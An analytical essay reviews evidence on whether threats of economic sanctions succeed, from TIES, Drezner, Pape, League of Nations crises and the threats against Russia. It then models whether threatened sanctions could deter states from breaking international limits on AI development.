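*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the TIES dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions on a single target. The senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567.

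To count as a threat, a statement only has to raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the behaviour the sender objects to. If nobody mentions the sanctions again for a year, the coders treat the case as over. They leave out standing threats, such as American laws that promise sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism. Most states never meant to sponsor terrorism, so counting each of them as a success would make threats look far more effective than they are.

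Morgan and colleagues measure success in three ways. They know the final outcome of only 1,024 cases, so each measure gives two rates.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, fully or in part | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives way, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |
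| The coders judge that the sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The second measure is generous because it counts negotiated settlements as successes, and the sender usually gives something up in those too. Of its 576 successes, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after the sender had imposed sanctions. If cases with unknown outcomes count as failures, the success rate was 46% for cases that ended with a threat and 37% for those that went on to sanctions.

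The 46% overstates the chance that a threat will work because it excludes threats that failed and were carried out. Russia in 2022 would count as a case of imposed sanctions, so the failed threat would not lower the success rate for threats. A better measure divides the 262 successes by every case that included a threat. There were at least 567 of those and at most 1,412, since some senders impose sanctions without warning. On this coding, a threat succeeded by itself between 19% and 46% of the time.

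### Why successful threats are easy to miss

Sanctions cost both sides money. A target that would rather concede than endure them does best to concede before they start, so the sender never imposes them. A study of only imposed sanctions will therefore include most of the failures but miss many of the successes. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) set out to measure this selection effect.

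In the simplest bargaining model, where each side knows what the other will do, a government threatens sanctions only when the threat will work. In more realistic models, sanctions happen because one side misjudges the other's resolve, or because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain. The best-known dataset of the time, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, held 116 cases. Only five had ended before any sanctions were imposed, and the three researchers had judged four of those to be complete successes.

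Threats of sanctions in security disputes are hard to find because governments often make them in private and both sides may want to keep them secret. Drezner instead studied American trade, labour and environmental disputes, where the law sets out a procedure for threatening sanctions that leaves a record. He counted a threat as successful if the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

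| Subject of the dispute | Threat only: successes | Success rate | Sanctions imposed: successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 | 56% | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 | 58% | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 | 92% | 20 of 38 | 53% |
| All | 90 of 135 | 67% | 25 of 60 | 42% |

The success rate is 42% when only imposed sanctions are counted and 59%, or 115 of 195 cases, when threats are included. Threats succeeded much more often than imposed sanctions overall, though for trade barriers alone the difference falls just short of statistical significance, even by a lenient test. Since threats came before sanctions in these disputes, the threat alone was enough in 90 of the 195 cases, or 46%.

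The record can also overstate how often threats succeed. Drezner notes that governments may keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail, which leaves likely failures out of the record. The Biden administration made its threats despite its officials' doubts, so they were probably less likely to succeed than the average threat.

Successful deterrence is harder to count than successful compellence. Outsiders can see when a state changes a law after a threat, but if a state does not attack its neighbour, they usually can't tell whether the threat stopped it or whether it never planned to attack.

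### Quarrels between friends

Much of the record on sanctions threats consists of trade disputes between allies and close trading partners. All of Drezner's 195 cases concern trade or regulation. In TIES, 672 cases, or 48%, are purely about trade. The most frequent target is the United States, followed by Japan, South Korea, China and the European Union, and the second most frequent sender is Canada.

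Most of the other 52% are not about wars either. In 71 of the 186 non-trade cases between 2000 and 2005, the United States threatened to sanction members of the International Criminal Court unless they signed treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. A government can sign such a treaty, or lower a tariff, without fearing for its territory or its survival. In the decision rule, V (the value of winning) and L (the loss from holding back) are small, so a modest sanction is enough.

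Using TIES data, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) found in *Success of economic sanctions threats* that threats are much more likely to succeed when the target can expect a higher economic cost. They also found that threats do better relative to imposed sanctions when sender and target are close in the world's network of alliances. They attribute this to close partners being better at judging whether the other means what it says. In one of their examples, the United States threatened in 1991 to withhold $10 billion in loan support from Israel unless it stopped building settlements in the occupied territories, and the Israeli government gave way.

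The first finding gives some support to the view that a clear threat to freeze Russia's reserves would have helped. The second suggests that Moscow was badly placed to judge Western resolve. Walentek and colleagues also cite earlier research that found sanctions less likely to succeed in disputes over security.

Drezner anticipated the objection that trade disputes are too different from wars. He replied that a demand to rewrite domestic law is also a political demand, and that even if sanctions fail more often in security disputes, the successes should still come mostly at the threat stage. That defends his claim about selection, but it also means that nobody can apply his 67% rate to invasions. His earlier model gives a reason to expect a much lower rate. A state that expects more conflict with the sender, as Russia's leaders did with the West, holds out because it worries that giving way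 now will weaken it in the next dispute.

Drezner does list some political successes for threats of sanctions, including one against Moscow. In 1990 the first President Bush made a trade agreement with the Soviet Union conditional on Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to use force in Lithuania, which had declared independence. But in January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius and 14 civilians died, so at best the threat delayed the violence and perhaps limited it.

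Drezner had earlier recorded 39 occasions after the Cold War when Russia itself used or threatened sanctions, and 59% of them succeeded. The Kremlin had reason to know that economic threats can work on weaker neighbours that depend on trade with the country making them.

### Pape's recount

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, attacked the count from the other side. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had claimed 40 successes among 115 cases, about one in three. Pape, then at Dartmouth College, accepted a success only if it met three conditions:

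- The target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded.
- The sender threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed its behaviour.
- No other explanation for the change was more credible.

Pape counted only five of the 40 cases as successes for sanctions. He attributed 18 to military force, found no meaningful concession in eight, reclassified six as commercial disputes and called three indeterminate. Most of the five successes were minor. In one, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, and in another, Canada decided not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

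The original dataset lists six successes and 12 failures for sanctions meant to disrupt "military adventures", the category closest to Ukraine. Pape counts none of the six as a clear success. He attributes four to force and finds that in the fifth, Egypt refused to leave Yemen. He calls the sixth, the Dutch withdrawal from Indonesia, indeterminate because either American economic pressure or the rebels' strength would have been enough on its own.

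Some of these verdicts are too hard on sanctions. Britain and France invaded Egypt in November 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal and stopped within days. The United States had denied Britain the dollars it needed for oil, and the Soviet Union had hinted at a nuclear attack. Pape credits the Soviet threat, but he also quotes Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, telling his French counterpart that he could not go on without the United States. American displeasure surely mattered, and Suez may be the best example of economic pressure helping to stop an invasion. But Britain was an ally that depended on the United States for both money and protection, and Russia in 2022 depended on it for neither.

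Pape found no significant link between a target's economic losses and the success of sanctions, whereas Walentek and colleagues found a strong link between expected losses and the success of threats. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Pape had only five clear successes to study and could hardly have detected a link unless it was very strong. His dataset also contains almost no cases that ended with a threat, and a target that has let sanctions begin has already shown that the expected losses were not enough to make it yield. Pape's better argument is that nationalism leads people to put up with great hardship rather than give in to foreigners. Iraq, for example, did not yield in the 1990s although sanctions had cut its output by almost half.

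Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape replied a year later in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's study and Drezner's are compatible on the point that matters for Ukraine. Threats of sanctions often win concessions over regulations, but there is little evidence that sanctions alone stop wars.

### The League of Nations in the Balkans

Two of the five threat-only cases in the older dataset, Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, are also the closest historical comparisons with 2022. After the First World War, Article 16 of the League of Nations' covenant required members to cut all trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of the covenant. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that this threat had successes, above all against Yugoslavia and Greece. In *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*, a review of the book that also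 appeared in Lawfare, Farrell writes that the threat deterred both countries from war.

Pape's chronology makes the 1921 threats against Yugoslavia look more like compellence than deterrence. Yugoslav troops occupied positions in northern Albania on 2 November. Britain called for League of Nations sanctions on 7 November, and two days later Britain, France, Japan and Italy declared that Italy should restore Albania's borders if anyone violated them. Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw on 14 November.

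In October 1925, after a shooting at a border post, about 1,000 Greek troops entered Bulgaria. They halted the next day, when the Greek government learned that the League of Nations would discuss the matter and that a report of a Bulgarian invasion had been false. The League considered sanctions but chose a naval demonstration off Piraeus, the port of Athens, instead. Greece then agreed to withdraw.

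In both crises, Greek or Yugoslav troops had already crossed the border when the League acted, though the threat may have deterred them from going further. Pape credits military pressure in both cases. His argument is fairly strong for Greece because the League had rejected sanctions, although Article 16 was public and Athens knew that sanctions were possible. For Yugoslavia, he seems to break his own rule that if economic and military threats come only days apart, a case should count as indeterminate unless the target's leaders said at the time which one persuaded them. The two threats came two days apart, and he quotes no such statement.

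The threat was also more frightening in the 1920s than in 2022, because governments had just seen what an economic blockade could do. A CIA-published review of Mulder's book puts civilian deaths from the First World War blockade of Germany and Austria-Hungary at 300,000 to 400,000, with as many again in the Ottoman Middle East. Moscow's most recent experience was of the 2014 sanctions, and in February 2022 the Russian ambassador to Sweden said crudely that Russians did not care about sanctions and had become more self-sufficient.

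### Italy in 1923 and 1935

Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum* (2022) notes that the League failed to stop Italy from occupying the Greek island of Corfu in 1923, between the League's two Balkan successes. Italy left only after Greece paid compensation.

Ethiopia was a better test of deterrence, because Benito Mussolini spent much of 1935 openly shipping troops to East Africa. That September Britain promised the League that it would support collective resistance to aggression, and sent warships to the Mediterranean. Italy invaded on 3 October. In November League members banned loans and arms sales to Italy and stopped buying its goods, but they kept selling it oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France did not want to fight Italy, partly because they hoped for its help against Germany. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted the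 sanctions that summer.

| Crisis | Target | Force behind the economic threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, 1921 | Yugoslavia, a small new state | Italy, with the backing of three other powers | Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw within a fortnight |
| Corfu, 1923 | Italy, a great power | Little that Italy had to fear | Italy stayed until Greece paid |
| Bulgaria, 1925 | Greece, a small state | A naval demonstration | Greece agreed to withdraw within a week |
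| Ethiopia, 1935 | Italy | British warships, but no will to use them | Italy conquered the country |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia, a nuclear power | None, since Biden had ruled out troops | Russia invaded |

The threats worked against small states that also faced a stronger military power, and failed against large states that did not. Because size and military pressure go together in all five crises, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The stakes also differed, since Greece was giving up about 70 square kilometres that it had entered by mistake, while Mussolini and Putin each wanted a whole country.

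In Ethiopia, as in Ukraine, the senders spared oil because of what it might cost them.

Drawing on Mulder, Farrell also argues that League sanctions were more effective than most later writers have accepted, and that their effectiveness provoked a fierce reaction. Fear of being cut off encouraged Germany and Japan to expand. In the decision rule, this fear raises L, the loss from waiting, because a government that expects a blockade has a reason to seize raw materials while it can. A strong threat can therefore stop one attack but make a later one more likely.

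### Threats to make Russia stop

It is disputed whether a threat to cut Russia off from SWIFT restrained it in 2014–15. The main later threats against Moscow came in 2025, when the United States tried to compel Russia to stop the full-scale war it had already been fighting for three years.

Within days of returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump threatened Russia with tariffs and further sanctions. By then the United States bought so little from Russia that tariffs on Russian goods would hardly have mattered. On 14 July he threatened tariffs of about 100% on countries that traded with Russia unless there was a peace deal within 50 days. Two weeks later he brought the deadline forward to 8 August.

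This threat included a date and a figure, so it was more precise than those of 2021, but Trump did not carry it out as stated. On 6 August he ordered an extra 25% tariff on India for buying Russian oil, while China, a larger buyer of Russian energy, faced no such penalty. By the deadline he had agreed to meet Putin. They met in Alaska on 15 August, Putin did not agree to a ceasefire, and Trump put off further measures. When a deadline passes like this, the target has reason to lower q, its estimate of the chance that the next threat is real.

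The heavier measure came on 22 October 2025, when the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil. Russia still did not accept a ceasefire, and the war continued into 2026.

In February 2026 Trump removed the tariff on India, saying that India had committed to stop buying Russian oil. American pressure had won at least a promise from a friendly trading partner that could buy its oil elsewhere, but Russia continued the war. Later that month the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had relied on did not authorise tariffs, which made the threat harder to repeat.

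## Could threatened sanctions deter a state set on breaking AI limits?

Some researchers want governments to use sanctions to help enforce internationally agreed limits on developing or using AI, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. As of late November 2026, no known international agreement both sets a binding limit of this kind and threatens sanctions against states that break it.

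### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China lead in AI, so a limit would have little effect unless both joined it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. According to the official announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

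Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

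A threat of sanctions needs a limit that the target must not cross, and Washington and Beijing have not set one for AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Two proposals for enforcement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's draft treaty for doing this. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

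The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Enforcement would escalate roughly as follows:

1. Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement.
2. If the council finds that a member has broken the rules, it can order more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
3. Except in emergencies, members try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force.
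4. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware.

Scher and colleagues do not claim that the economic steps would be enough. They point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. Iran, their other main example, accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

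Sanctions matter even less in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They write that "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that could give one of them lasting dominance, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The methods range from spying and hidden cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They also want strict controls on chip sales, but mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

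Both works take their precedents mainly from nuclear and chemical arms control. The comparison with Russia that follows is an inference from the events of 2022 and should not be attributed to either proposal.

### If the stakes outweigh the sanctions

Putin seems to have expected to win before severe sanctions arrived. A government that expects to build superintelligence within a year or two could reason the same way. It might also expect superintelligence to make it too powerful to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the first state to build it might keep its advantage indefinitely, and that this hope could push governments to take bigger risks. Trump made a similar point after the Shenzhen summit, saying "whoever wins SI wins," using his own term for AI, as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026).

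The loss from waiting, L in the decision rule, could be just as large. A government may care little about building superintelligence first but be terrified that a rival will. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind.

The danger of losing control also gives governments a reason to hold back that Putin did not have. For an AI project, p is the chance of building a superintelligence that does what its owners want, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do that. A government that agreed with them would put p close to zero and would hardly need deterring. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore help deter them by making success look less likely, as arming Ukraine might have done in 2021. Scher and colleagues expect most states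 to sign up to an AI limit once they understand the risk. But the Russian case suggests that some leaders may be hard to convince, because the people running a secret AI project would have as much reason to play down its dangers as Russia's army had to exaggerate its strength.

### If the target doubts the threat

In 2014 and 2022 Western governments spared the Russian exports they needed most. Washington has similar reasons to limit sanctions over AI, since American chip and cloud companies would lose sales if a large customer were cut off. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" rules on AI but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

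On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but those headquartered in the United States are exempt. The exemption may be justified, because Washington can supervise its own companies more easily than foreign ones, but it still looks a lot like the exceptions that led Moscow to doubt Western threats.

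China can also retaliate against sanctions. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. China has already used this power by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. In May 2026 those exports were still about 50% below their level before the restrictions, according to The Next Web. Europe's dependence on Russian gas was enough to make Moscow doubt that Europe would risk cutting ties completely.

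One advantage of a coalition to withhold chips is that it would need fewer governments than the 2022 coalition against Russia. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. A handful of governments could therefore block much of the supply, whereas any of the EU's 27 members could have vetoed EU sanctions on Russia.

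Cutting off finance and trade would take a much wider coalition, and the existing blocs are loose. Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 countries that aims to secure the supply of AI technology, is based on a non-binding declaration. In July 2026 China launched a rival AI organisation, which already has 37 members, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia and Singapore kept up their own AI contacts with Beijing just after a new Pax Silica declaration in November.

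### If the target expects punishment anyway

The United States already bars the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, although China has broken no international AI limit. The best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, an older model. Threatening to withhold the newest chips if China broke a future limit would add no further punishment, because China already can't buy them. In the decision rule, q0 is the chance that a state is punished even if it doesn't break the limit, and for these chips q0 is already 1.

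Beijing also has good reason to think the controls will stay whatever it does, because their declared purpose is to win a race. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after the summit. China would be more justified than Putin was in saying that punishment would come "in any case", because Western governments had always tied their sanctions on Russia to something Russia had done.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let its members buy AI chips and use them under inspection, so a state that broke the rules would lose something valuable. For this to work with China, Washington would have to allow chip sales to China that it now blocks. Trump says he wants to sell only "older chips", and has suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

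It would also need a forum to negotiate such a bargain. The Board of Trade that the two countries created in May covers only "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, that leaves out advanced chips, AI and export controls.

The United States has not used its heaviest financial sanctions against China, so a promise to withhold them unless China broke an AI limit would still have value. The threat would be more believable if Washington reserved these sanctions for AI and did not also threaten them over Taiwan or trade.

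### If the target has prepared

China is trying to make its own AI chips, much as Russia tried to replace Western parts and payment systems. In May 2026 Nvidia had not yet shipped any H200 chips to the Chinese buyers that Washington had cleared. In November Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the chip, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own. Trump has also said that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

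Weak orders are better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what its factories can do. A government may steer its companies away from foreign chips to give local manufacturers customers, even before domestic chips are good enough. Bessent says the Chinese are "probably many years behind", but he has a political reason to say so because the administration needs to show that its controls work and that selling older chips is safe.

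Russia's experience suggests checking whether a state's substitutes depend on other countries. A Chinese chip made with foreign machines and memory would leave China exposed to sanctions, much as holding euros left Russia exposed. Scher and colleagues accept that China is developing its own chip supply chain but think any country would struggle to copy the whole chain in secret.

China's preparations, like Russia's, could weaken a threat of sanctions even if they are flawed. But building a chip industry takes many years, far longer than selling a central bank's dollars, so a threat to cut off chips and machines probably loses force slowly. Each new export control, however, gives China another reason to build faster.

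### A breach that nobody sees

Satellite images showed the Russian army on Ukraine's border, and the invasion itself was obvious. A state might break an AI limit in secret, so the effect of threatened sanctions would also depend on whether other states could detect the violation.

Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues are more cautious and would combine satellite images with records of chip sales and electricity use, inspections, spying and protection for whistleblowers. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would, in a little over four years, take fewer than 10^22, the treaty's lower threshold, below which monitoring stops. This is why they would restrict research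 on better training methods as well as large training runs.

Detection fits into the decision rule as one more probability. Let d be the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that others discover the breach in time to act. If nobody discovers it, the state runs the same risk of sanctions as one that obeyed the limit. The added cost of breaking the limit is therefore d(q − q0)S. A state that tries to build superintelligence and fails may still lose to its rival, so the version of the rule in which a failed attempt does not avoid L fits best. The state breaks the limit if

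**p(V + L) − W > d(q − q0)S**

The numbers in the table are invented. The leaders would gain 100 from success, spend 20 on the project and lose 60 under sanctions. They put the chance of sanctions at 90% if others catch them and 10% if they obey.

| Case | Chance of success (p) | Loss from waiting (L) | Chance of detection (d) | Added cost of sanctions | Cost needed to deter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
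| Detection is certain | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 48 | 24 | Obeys |
| Detection is unlikely | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 24 | Breaks the limit |
| Hiding also slows the project | 0.3 | 10 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 13 | Obeys |
| The state fears that a rival will win | 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 48 | 60 | Breaks the limit |
| The state is confident of success | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 48 | 79 | Breaks the limit |

With these numbers, the doubtful state in the first two rows obeys only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%. Sanctions can make up for weak detection, but they have to be much larger. Suppose sanctions of just over 30 would deter a state if detection were certain. If the chance of detection is only 40%, sanctions must exceed 75 to deter the same state.

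Monitoring can help even when it would probably miss the breach. A state that wants to stay hidden has to use fewer chips, spread them out and trust fewer researchers, which makes success less likely. In the third row, the lower chance of success is enough to deter the state, although the chance of detection is still only 40%.

### Cutting off the means as well as punishing

An AI project cannot train a large model without chips, so withholding them, unlike imposing financial sanctions, is denial as well as punishment, and it lowers p in the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests.

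The effect is strongest against a state that does not yet have the chips. A state that already has large data centres could use them to break the limit, and Scher and colleagues admit that it might do so quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a ban on new ones would eventually hurt the state, but perhaps not before it had finished. If a government hoarded chips after hearing the threat, its stockpile would also soon lose value, whereas the gold Russia might have bought after a public threat to its reserves would have kept its value.

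Some technical measures could disable chips a state already has. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need regular permission to keep working and shut down if moved to the wrong country. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently turn off each other's data centres. These measures would work far faster than a trade ban, if governments agreed to install them and nobody found a way round them. But Scher and colleagues say current remote monitoring probably has security flaws, and a country might reasonably fear that its rival would use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

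### Time to react

Training one of the largest models generally takes months, so other governments may have time to respond before the model exists. Under the draft treaty, a state accused of a breach has five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council calls for an inspection. By comparison, Western governments froze Russia's reserves within days of the invasion but took more than nine months to cap the price of its oil.

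The extra time is useful only if the sanctions also work quickly. If others discover a six-month training run halfway through, only three months remain for sanctions to change the government's mind. Russia's output hardly fell in 2022, even after the reserve freeze. For results within months, cutting off power, chips or cloud services looks more promising than general economic pressure.

Once a training run has started, the threat has to make the government stop, which is compellence and usually harder than deterrence. But stopping a secret project may be easier than withdrawing an army, because a government could shut down a hidden data centre and deny any wrongdoing, whereas Putin would have had to bring his troops home publicly.

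### When the offender leads the coalition

The United States organised the sanctions on Russia, and China might be the only other country with enough economic power to lead sanctions over AI. They are also the two countries most able to break an AI limit. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so an American president who suspected China of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

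Any country seems unlikely to impose severe sanctions on the United States, because other countries depend on its currency, its chips and often its military. China could withhold refined minerals, but it probably could not persuade most American allies to join it. If China broke the limits, the United States could assemble a stronger coalition, though the economic cost would be much higher than that of sanctioning Russia in 2022.

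The draft treaty does not solve this problem. The council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. To compensate, the draft lets each country monitor the other with its own intelligence services and lets any member act alone on credible evidence. That avoids the veto that worried Western governments in 2022, but the draft authorises sabotage and force. Between the two leading powers, the result is close to the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and sanctions play a small part.

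Sanctions look more useful against smaller states that depend on one of the two powers for chips and trade. Past threats have worked best against states like these, but mostly in disputes where much less was at stake.

### Tempted or determined

A tempted state would like to break the limit, but would hold back if it expected to be caught and punished for doing so and left alone if it complied. A determined state is so confident of winning, or so afraid of losing, that no sanctions its opponents could agree on would outweigh the stakes.

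In 2026, China looks more tempted to break AI limits than set on breaking them. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the May summit, one contributor writes that Beijing worries about powerful American cyber tools it cannot obtain, which gives it a reason to support rules on misuse. But China also sees AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leapfrog its rivals. Washington has similarly mixed motives, since it wants safeguards but also wants to stay ahead.

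Threatened sanctions have a fair chance of deterring a state that is tempted to break AI limits, because many of the mistakes made before Russia's 2022 invasion were avoidable. Governments could agree on the penalties before a breach and decide in advance what evidence would trigger them. They could reserve some severe penalties for breaches of the AI limit alone, and give states that comply something they would hate to lose, such as access to good chips. A tempted state should also be easier to deter if the governments threatening sanctions have already accepted some loss themselves, as Germany did too late when it stopped Nord Stream 2.

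If the leaders of a determined state expect a decisive lead, more sanctions would probably achieve as little as they would have against Putin if he expected to take Kyiv in two days. The remaining options are to make success less likely, by withholding chips or threatening sabotage, or to reduce what the state fears it will lose by waiting. A threat to bomb Chinese or American data centres would be hard to believe because carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers.

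Reducing the fear of waiting may be easier for AI than it was for Ukraine. Putin feared losing Ukraine to the West, and the West could not remove that fear without giving up Ukraine's right to choose its allies. A state that fears losing an AI race mainly needs to know that its rival is not racing. Inspections can show this, so they both raise d and lower L. In the table, the fearful state would obey if inspections cut its loss from waiting from 100 to 10. But the United States and China would have to let each other inspect their most sensitive data centres.

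Other governments may not be able to tell whether a state is determined to break the limit or only tempted to, just as American and European intelligence services disagreed about Putin's intentions in the winter of 2021–22. Treating a determined state as merely tempted would repeat the mistake made that winter. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a tempted state that is cut off from chips and threatened with sabotage whether or not it complies has less to lose by breaking the limit and more to fear from waiting.
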